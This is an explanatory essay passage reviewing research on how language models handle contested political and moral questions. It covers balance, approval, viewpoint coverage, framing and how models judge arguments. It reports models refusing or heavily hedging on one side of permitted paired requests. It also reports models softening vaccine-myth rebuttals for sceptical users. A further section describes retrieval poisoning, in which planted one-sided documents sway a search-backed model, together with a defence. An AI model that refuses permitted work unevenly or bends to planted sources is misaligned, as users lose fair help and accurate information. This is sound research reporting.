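To combine results from different topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each debate on political scales. The social scale runs from libertarian (favouring personal freedom) to authoritarian (favouring order and tradition), and the economic scale runs from left to right. Abolishing capital punishment counts as libertarian, and banning private military companies counts as left-wing. A score above zero means an answer emphasises libertarian or left-wing arguments more. A model that treated every listed argument alike would score 0.04 on the social scale and 0.06 on the economic scale, because the lists contain slightly more libertarian and left-wing arguments.

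All eight models scored above zero on both the social and economic scales for coverage, priority and elaboration. Priority averaged 0.30 on the social scale and 0.18 on the economic scale, while elaboration averaged 0.23 and 0.31. Only Grok 4's score for coverage of economic topics didn't exceed the level for equal treatment. On social topics, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument, and models disproportionately dismissed authoritarian arguments. Grok's answer on capital punishment went the other way, so you can't tell from a model's average what any one user will see.

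The lean is consistent, but it doesn't show that the models are wrong. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis, "not whether the emphasized arguments are sound". Their standard of equal treatment assumes that any listed argument deserves as much emphasis as any other. For example, the case for banning women from combat includes the claim that women can't overcome physical, emotional or mental barriers. A model's score moves towards the libertarian end of the scale whether it rejects this sweeping claim or simply prefers libertarian conclusions.

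The economic results come from only nine topics, and some of the models were already old when the researchers tested them in July and August 2026. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024.

The answers also stated positions or recommended compromises, which took up between 10% and 23% of their words, depending on the model. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the share was about 12%, although OpenAI and Google want their chatbots to hold back on such questions. The wording of the request may partly explain this. It included an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, and a model may write a conclusion when asked for an essay on whether to abolish something.

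### Do people on both sides approve?

Word counts can't show whether supporters of the death penalty would recognise a chatbot's case for it as their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI has proposed asking people on each side whether an answer represents them fairly. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with 7,434 Americans in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

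They define the most neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". Suppose supporters and opponents of the death penalty rate three answers from 0 to 1. An answer that argues for executions gets 0.74 from supporters and 0.48 from opponents, a balanced answer gets 0.68 and 0.69, and a vague answer gets 0.60 from both. The vague answer has no gap between the sides, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the balanced one. The other two are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no available answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of these two, the balanced answer has the smaller gap, so it has maximum equal approval.

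The study covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including the death penalty, abortion and gun control. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. They collected ordinary answers from five models and had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answers gave each side one paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs, without taking a side. Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings.

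| Answer | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
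| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A score of 0.5 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed that they approved of an answer, and 0.75 means that they agreed. The balanced answers therefore got fairly mild approval, but from both sides. They had maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, compared with at most 15% for any other kind of answer. For four of the five models, the ordinary answers got more approval from the liberal side. Grok's ordinary answers got about equal approval from both sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer got at least as much approval from both sides and more from one.

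GPT-5.4's ordinary answers had the largest gap between the two sides, but the gap almost disappeared when it was instructed to balance them. A developer can therefore remove most of this lean with instructions, without training a new model. However, because the instructions required paragraphs of equal length on every issue, the answers could not show that one side had a better case.

People's approval fell by less than 10% on average when they read a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to the other side being included at all. That objection might be intolerance, but it might also be a reasonable complaint about false balance. Most people would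 rightly disapprove of a balanced answer about slavery for the same reason.

Some participants complained of false balance in their comments. One wrote about school vouchers, which help parents pay for private schools, that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, at roughly one for every 250 balanced answers that people read. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers, and about a tenth of their comments on those answers mentioned false balance. The share of misleading answers could be higher, because people can complain about a missing fact only if they already know it. The philosopher Giulia Terzian's radio listeners, for example, had no way to tell that the evidence on climate change was one-sided.

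The fairness ratings also call for caution, because people were almost as likely to agree that an answer was fair when it argued only for their own side as when it was balanced, with a difference of at most 2% on average. Ratings for all seven statements also tended to rise and fall together, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that they measured something stable. The pattern also suggests that when people call an answer fair or say it summarises an issue well, they are partly reporting whether they liked it.

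Their method does avoid the common mistake of treating every dispute as one between liberals and conservatives. Attitudes to the death penalty were only loosely related to that division, so a test that asked Democrats and Republicans to rate an answer about executions would put many people on the wrong side of the question.

### Does a model help both sides equally?

Many people want only one side. One user may ask for an editorial defending the death penalty while another asks for one against it. A model might write only the second, or write both but add a paragraph of objections to the first. Each user sees only the response to their own request, so neither would notice the difference. OpenAI's rules allow a user to request a one-sided argument, so a model that follows those rules should help both users.

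Researchers test this by making paired requests for opposite views. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used a marking scheme from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They asked 11 models to write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. A typical request was for a news article supporting environmental policies. They used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether the tested model had helped one side more or treated both alike in each pair of articles. They also used it to score each article from 1 to 5 on compliance with the request and, separately, on hedging, which includes opposing arguments, caveats and expressions of doubt.

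The marking scheme detects refusals and grudging help that a two-sided answer would never reveal. It doesn't require good help, because declining both requests also counts as equal treatment. It also isn't designed to detect false balance, so a model that wrote equally polished essays for and against slavery would pass.

Gemini 3 Flash judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs to be uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When the help was uneven, models favoured the side arguing for the stated position 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it. On those three topics, the favoured articles supported gender policies, migration and environmental policies. Articles for the other side contained more hedging, and models refused to write them nearly three times as often. Refusals were rare, though, and three models accounted for 84% of them.

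Some of this hedging may have been justified. An article against environmental policies might repeat false claims about the climate, and a model that added a correction would get a higher hedging score. The researchers didn't separate useful corrections from grudging ones. A fairer scheme would measure whether a model corrects false claims on both sides by the same standard, even if one side needs more correction.

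The overall failure rate also depends heavily on which model does the marking. Three models marked the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 14.1% of them uneven, while GPT-5.4-mini rated only 2.8% uneven. The third, Cohere's Command A, seems to have applied the refusal scale in reverse, and it rated its own articles as even-handed much more often than the other two did. All three agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help, so those findings are more reliable than the 14.5% figure. Amayuelas and colleagues didn't have people mark the pairs, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

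The researchers also measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own articles for and against, for each topic and language. The language of the request explained 62% of the systematic differences in position, compared with 12% for everything to do with the choice of model. A user who asks in Thai may therefore get a passage closer to one side than a user who asks the same model in English, although the translations of the requests may account for some of the difference. But these systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation. Nearly all the rest came from how the researchers worded the request, so a test that uses one English prompt reveals little about how a model usually behaves.

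A passage halfway between two opposing articles isn't necessarily accurate. If one article is mostly false, a passage near the middle will probably be partly false.

### How many of the views people hold does an answer include?

An answer can treat two sides equally and still leave out a third. An answer on capital punishment might include the view that every murder should be punished by execution and the view that no crime should be, but leave out the view that only terrorists should be executed. Researchers who worry about this want models to cover the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time.

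Elinor Poole-Dayan, one of the two researchers who measured argument salience, published a benchmark for this with several others in 2026. According to Stray and colleagues, it measures what proportion of the views within the window an answer includes, and its study had 1,208 participants. Stray and colleagues object that adding another view always improves the score. An answer that listed 20 views on the death penalty would score well even if nobody wanted to read it.

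*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) also points out that a varied answer may include positions nobody in the relevant population supports. A good test therefore needs to measure both coverage, here meaning the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people in a country hold five views on the death penalty, and an answer presents four of them plus four that nobody there holds, its coverage is 80% but its validity is only 50%.

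Both ratios depend on whose views count. The range of acceptable opinion about executions differs between Texas and France, and an answer that covers one may not cover the other. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on models and human disagreement, and only four met their criteria for research on covering the range of views. All four treated the population as a whole instead of comparing countries or groups within it.

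In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include more views. They used descriptions of social situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. During training, a model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program matched the perspectives in each answer one to one with the references. The model received up to 1.5 points for covering the references, up to 0.3 for making its perspectives distinct from each other, and a little for correct formatting.

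When the training gave no points for distinctness, the model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. With those points, the length levelled off and coverage was about the same. When the researchers made distinctness as valuable as coverage, coverage fell by about a fifth or more.

Training worked well on the researchers' own test, which estimates how far an answer expresses the reference perspectives. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 47.2, compared with 21.0 for the untrained version with an ordinary prompt and 39.2 for GPT-5.4 with a prompt that asked for several perspectives. On an adjusted version of the Overton benchmark, which uses different questions, the trained model scored 0.428. That was higher than the untrained model's 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives, but lower than GPT-5.4's 0.441.

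An AI model first wrote the references and people only checked them, though Fu and colleagues describe them as genuine human perspectives. The researchers acknowledge that these perspectives may be biased towards the values of majority groups. The scoring also doesn't depend on whether a perspective is valid, so a model loses no points for inventing one, provided it differs from the model's other perspectives.

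This kind of training doesn't reward a model for saying which views are well supported. A society can consider a view acceptable even when the arguments for it are terrible. In much of the United States in 1850, the Overton window included the defence of slavery, and a model that covered the window perfectly would have presented that defence as one reasonable perspective among several.

### Accurate answers that score badly

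An answer about capital punishment could present both sides' best arguments and then add that research can't show whether executions deter murder. That sentence is accurate and useful, but it would probably lower the answer's coverage score and increase its assertion asymmetry. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's instructions to the marking model include a sample answer that says the evidence for deterrence is weak, and they describe that answer as raising the deterrence argument only to reject it. If a user had asked for an essay in favour of the death penalty, the same sentence would count as hedging. Supporters of executions might also approve of the answer less. No measure of this kind would give the answer extra credit for being accurate about deterrence.

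Conversely, a model could hide the weakness of the deterrence argument, give both sides equally confident paragraphs, and score well for even emphasis and perhaps for approval. It could do the same for a case that is weak throughout, producing an iron man. People on that side would be pleased with it as long as it still reached their conclusion, and their opponents might not know enough to object.

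Stray and colleagues concede that approval isn't the same as truth, which is partly why they chose disputes about values. They also expect that seeking equal approval will make answers more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments for the other side and weak arguments for their own. As evidence that partisans can do this kind of checking, they cite research in which political motives improved crowd-sourced fact-checking. They leave it to future studies to test whether this works for AI answers.

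This check should work best where each side knows the other's usual mistakes. An experienced campaigner against the death penalty, for example, will probably notice an exaggerated claim about deterrence. But most people who rate answers aren't campaigners, and some errors suit both sides. Supporters and opponents might both approve of an answer in which each side claims that the statistics support it, although the National Research Council found that the statistics support neither.

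Their rule for choosing which views to include has a similar limitation. They suggest representing a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible. They address the worry that this could spread terrible ideas by arguing that an idea with so many believers is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate tend to attack democracy. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to violence. These are reasonable arguments for letting people hear a popular view, but they don't justify making it look well supported.

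Stray and colleagues defend neutrality mainly because it preserves trust. They take this from research on mediation, where neutrality helps keep both sides willing to take part. If liberals and conservatives each relied on their own AI, they would lose a shared source of information, and their other disagreements would become harder to resolve. Stray and colleagues think society needs some widely used AIs that people on all sides trust, but not that every AI should be neutral. In their study, people who approved of an answer were more likely to say they trusted the AI and would use it again.

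Trust is a good reason to treat people on both sides with respect and to state their arguments as they would, but a weaker reason to leave out unwelcome evidence, because a trusted source isn't much use to people if it never tells them they are mistaken. Stray and colleagues seem to agree. They reject the idea that a neutral AI should avoid changing anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. They write that if one side truly has better arguments, "they *should* persuade".

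A developer could combine the two aims by first ruling out answers that misstate the evidence, then choosing the remaining answer that the two sides approve of most equally. How much this would lower approval is unknown. Of the participants who liked a model's ordinary answer, 24% praised its accuracy, compared with 13% of those who liked a balanced answer. People seem to notice when an answer is informative, so including an accurate sentence about deterrence might lower approval less than a developer would fear. Stray and colleagues have released their questions and answers, so someone could add that sentence to the balanced answers on the death penalty and ask supporters and opponents to rate them again.

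## Can a model tell which moral argument is stronger?

A chatbot that gives weaker arguments less space, or tells users which premises have poor support, has to judge the arguments first. To do this, it has to check facts, such as whether research shows that executions deter murder, check whether each argument is valid, and weigh moral premises, such as whether giving murderers what they deserve justifies some risk of killing innocent people. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. Checking facts exposes false premises, and checking logic exposes invalid steps and principles that would also justify absurd conclusions, but neither shows which of two defensible moral premises matters more.

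Researchers can check a model's facts and logic against known answers, but they have none for how to weigh moral premises. Most experiments on this weighing therefore change something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, and see whether the model's answer changes too. A model that opposes executions under one wording and supports them under another can't be basing its answers on the strength of the arguments. But a model can give consistent answers without judging the arguments well, for example by always siding with the harsher punishment.

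### Checking facts

Users often express doubt when they ask about science, and a sycophantic model might respond by presenting settled findings as one view among several. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the imaginary user was neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. A program searched 135,000 answers for phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or treated both sides as comparable.

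None of the three models responded with false balance. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often, and Mistral hardly changed. Users' worry had almost no effect on any of the models, so Llama was apparently responding to the doubt itself.

The results were less reassuring on vaccines, where Llama's rebuttals of myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. As the user grew steadily more sceptical over a five-turn conversation about climate, Llama also stated facts less firmly, although it rebutted myths more firmly. Cheon then trained simple classifiers to detect strong scepticism from the models' internal activity. They succeeded every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time with Mistral, which suggests that Mistral's answers stayed stable partly because its internal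 activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

These models are much weaker than the leading ones, and counting phrases is a crude way to measure what an answer conveys. Settled science is also an easier test than deterrence, where the research is inconclusive. If a user doubts that executions deter anyone, a model makes its answer worse by asserting more firmly that they do or that they don't.

Models can also mistake the appearance of evidence for evidence. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an "authority bias" in which models that grade other models' answers give too much credit to famous institutions and phrases such as "studies show". A model with this bias might accept Justice Scalia's mistaken error rate because he was a Supreme Court justice.

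### Checking validity

Many people would accept the conclusion of the argument "All executions are killings. Some killings are wrong. Therefore, some executions are wrong." But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the wrongful killings might not include any executions. Someone who already opposes the death penalty could easily miss this.

Language models make a similar mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tests this with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the one about executions. The examples cover all 64 types of syllogism and include valid arguments with implausible content and invalid ones with plausible content. Models tend to confuse validity with plausibility, whereas a model that understood validity would ignore the content. *BiasScope* describes a related bias in which a model marking an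 answer checks only whether the conclusion is correct and overlooks circular reasoning or a word used in two senses.

Both problems could affect an answer about capital punishment. If a model finds abolition more plausible, it may accept an invalid argument for abolition but catch the same mistake in an argument for executions. Most models researchers have tested give more emphasis to arguments for libertarian positions such as abolition.

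Real moral arguments are harder to judge than syllogisms because people often leave premises unstated. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects criticisms of philosophical arguments, with ratings for how strong and correct each criticism is and how central its target is to the argument. Generally more capable models were also better at judging these criticisms. But in one example the researchers present as a failure, a model rated a criticism 0.9 out of 1 for strength and concluded that it almost completely refuted its target. Showing models a few examples first prevented some of these failures but not all.

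Models will probably improve fastest at logic, since developers can generate problems with known answers and reward models for solving them. The best models of late 2026 already reason far better than those of 2025. A chatbot can also state the premises and the conclusion separately, as in the five-line arguments about capital punishment, so users can check the reasoning themselves.

### What changes a model's position?

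Adding bad arguments to one side shouldn't help that side much. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how far nine models' answers shifted when the number of arguments on each side changed. The study used 107 disputed questions and about 1,000 human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model had to choose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The researchers asked each question in six neutral wordings, 15 times per wording. Five models answered all 107 questions, and the other four answered ten on which the first five had disagreed sharply.

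Without any arguments to read, the five models opposed the death penalty in 82% of their answers and supported it in 17%. Since 17% is close to one in six, just one of the six wordings may have produced nearly all the support.

Models usually moved towards the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it always favoured taking them down after reading only arguments for doing so, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one question on which a single opposing argument changed more than half of their answers. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, always opposed the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it, but adding one argument in favour cut its opposition to 7%.

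Triedman and Shmatikov don't say how easily a model should change its position. A good argument that someone hasn't considered is an excellent reason to change position. But Llama's training data presumably included the main arguments about the Affordable Care Act, so reading one of them again is unlikely to have justified such a large change. Models from different companies also tended to respond to the same arguments, with a typical correlation of 0.51. This may be because they recognised good arguments or because they learned similar habits from similar training data.

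*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested this more directly by giving models arguments that an earlier study had classed as strong or weak. Only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small showed some ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones on drilling for oil. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on the DREAM Act, a proposed American immigration law.

Chatbots that search the web are open to manipulation if they are swayed by how many documents support each side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted accurate but one-sided documents in a searchable collection and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. Another model scored each answer as 1 if it supported the proposal in question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When planted supportive documents made up about 6% of the debate documents on each topic, the average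 score was 0.12. At about 19%, it was 0.37, meaning that 37 more answers per 100 supported the proposal than opposed it. Planting opposing documents had a similar effect in the other direction. Checking each claim would not have revealed the problem, because the claims were true.

As a remedy, the researchers used a small program to sort the search results by the side they took, then gave the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. They also told the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. Together, these steps brought the average score to 0.02 in both directions, even with the largest number of planted documents. The instruction alone worked much less well, leaving scores of 0.26 and −0.29.

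Choosing equal numbers of documents for each side protects a chatbot from anyone who floods the web with documents, but it can also create false balance. Yang and colleagues used only questions without a widely accepted answer. If a user asked whether slavery was wrong, the same program would search as far as the fiftieth result for two documents defending slavery. An average of zero is also a poor sign of balance, because a model that strongly supported half the proposals and strongly opposed the rest would achieve it. Choosing documents by quality would be better, but that requires the program to judge quality, which is the original problem.

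The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the prompt contains nothing else. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, including one about a poor repairman who could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, that he should rob the store or that he should not. One would normally expect a model that disagrees with the first statement to agree with the second.

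Four small open models often failed this test. Across the dilemmas, they agreed with 24% of the statements that someone should act and disagreed with 77% of the statements that the person should not, so they rejected about three quarters of the statements under either wording. Eight American commercial models were more consistent on average, with figures of 25% and 34%, but on the robbery their figures were 40% and 98%. Pairs of the 16 models agreed 73% of the time on the positive wording and only 59% on the negative one.

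These figures exaggerate how many models approve of robbery. People who read a sample of 198 answers found that 38% of those counted as endorsing an action didn't endorse it, often because the model argued against the action in its explanation. In 13% of the sample, the explanation contradicted the model's choice. The models had to choose before explaining, which may have made these contradictions more common. On a scale from 0 (perfectly stable) to 1 (a complete reversal), the ordinary version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 and a version that reasons before answering scored 0.20. A chatbot that reasons first will probably be more stable, but none of the 16 models was perfectly stable.

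Irrelevant emotional details can affect models too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites an experiment in which such details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Do models judge as they write?

A model's neutrality can depend on its task. In the tests on ProCon questions, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time when it was given no arguments. It stopped refusing when given arguments, even an equal number for each side.

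*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compared how five models behaved in three roles, using about 900 questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. As a writer, a model could take either side or call the question debatable. As a judge, it either compared two short answers for opposite sides, with ties allowed, or scored each answer separately out of ten. In the third role, two copies of the model debated for three rounds and another copy picked the winner.

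The models were generally most neutral when writing and took sides much more often when judging, especially when they compared two answers directly. In moral dilemmas they often favoured saving more lives, and they preferred arguments for vegetarianism based on health and the environment. When the researchers changed which models debated, the judges declared ties about as often as before. The researchers conclude that a judge's initial position may matter more than the debate.

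Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have given models only "a facade of neutrality". But a judge can also prefer an answer because it is better. The judges' instructions covered helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and two answers on opposite sides can differ in all of these. When judges scored answers separately, they often gave two well-argued answers the same score. The models' neutrality when writing answers also depended partly on the format. In an early test, GPT-4o often took a side unless the researchers explicitly offered a neutral option.

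A chatbot that gives a neutral answer about capital punishment may still favour one side when it compares the arguments. This also matters for training, because developers often use one model to score another's answers. If the scoring model favours abolition, it may give higher scores to answers that treat abolitionist arguments more favourably, even though the developer asked for neutrality.

A model that favours one side might write a worse case for the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 moral and other disputed questions, five times each, and treated its most common answer as its belief. They discarded the questions on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated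 each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the writer believed, it rated arguments against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Models also gave more evidence and examples when they argued against their beliefs, which the researchers suggest may make these arguments look better.

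The debates don't show that models write worse cases for positions they reject, because Haiku may already have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. It picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were debating. Some of the questions also had a fairly clear answer, so the side a model believed may have been easier to defend. GPT-5's ratings don't show that the opposing cases were better either, since a model can turn a weak argument into an iron man by adding examples. To find out whether two steelmen are equally good, researchers would need people who hold each position to read them, but this experiment used only models as judges.

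### Does training on better arguments help?

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for arguing well would make it better at judging moral questions. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic program confirmed that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties in each dilemma. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the perspective of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair, in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

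The model was a reasonable judge of what people like. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, its choice matched people's 79% of the time, and 93% of the time if people had a strong preference. Training on these preferences had mixed results:

| How often the model... | Before training | After training |
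|---|---|---|
| changed its choice when two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided account. In almost half the conflicts, it still sided with whichever person told the story. It also became slightly worse at interpreting fables.

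The trained model also used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". Early in training, its answer to a dilemma about state executions included the explanation that people have dignity because they are rational agents. Its later answer included the line "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". A user might find the later answer more convincing, but someone who thinks consequences matter would learn less from it about the case against that view.

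De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may learn to start from whatever premise the user supplies, because that is the easiest way to reach one. If a user says that executions obviously deter murder and asks whether the state should keep them, such a model would accept the claim and argue confidently from it. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also trained only one size of model, ran each version of the training once and didn't have anyone rate the model's arguments, so a larger model or a different reward might do better.

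Showing the original model four worked examples chosen for the purpose, without any training, produced even steadier choices. The model changed its choice only 2.1% of the time when the options swapped places, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. A developer who measured only consistency would have judged the method very successful and missed the framing problem.

### What could count as weighing correctly?

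The logic program in that experiment could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not determine which one mattered more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that ethics has no rule-based checker like the ones developers use to train models in subjects with verifiable answers. Any test of whether a model weighs moral premises correctly therefore needs some other standard.

One way to test how well a model weighs moral arguments is to compare it with experts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* gives the most favourable evidence for models, reporting that they match or exceed human experts both at identifying morally relevant facts and at weighing moral considerations. This is a good reason to let a model suggest considerations that a user has missed, since people who disagree about the death penalty can still agree that an answer should have mentioned wrongful convictions. It is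 a weaker reason to rely on the model's weighing, because experts disagree with each other, and a model that has absorbed a particular group's values from its training data will do well in a test marked by that group.

Public opinion is a worse standard, since popular views can rest on bad arguments. Radharapu and colleagues compared models' judgements with how people divided on some of their questions, and found that the most decisive models matched those divisions least well. This shows that the models failed to represent disagreement, but not that they weighed the arguments badly.

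Testing a model on settled moral questions can at least expose very bad judgement. A model that rates the case for slavery about as highly as the case against it should not be used to assess moral arguments. But this test is easy to pass, and passing it doesn't show that a model can assess a dispute in which both sides have a defensible case.

A more useful test would compare versions of the same argument that differ by one known defect. Researchers could give a model the five-line argument that some murderers deserve to die, then a version with an invalid step, and a third that also implies that the state should rape rapists. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty should agree that the first version is the strongest. The researchers could make the bad versions longer, change their order, or add more bad arguments to check that the model wasn't relying on length, order or number. They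 could also include arguments for abolition with equally serious defects and check whether the model detected them as often.

Researchers could extend this test to arguments from real debates by having people rate criticisms of those arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* already supplies such ratings for philosophical arguments. For capital punishment, researchers could ask both retributivists and abolitionists to rate each criticism, and score a model only on those that both groups accept or both reject. A retributivist can admit that a criticism of her argument succeeds without giving up her view, so the two groups might agree about criticisms more often than their conclusions suggest.

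These tests would mostly measure whether a model can find false premises, invalid steps and unwelcome implications. Existing evidence gives some support for using models for this, provided someone checks their work against sources and explicit premises. It gives much less support for letting them decide which moral premise matters more.
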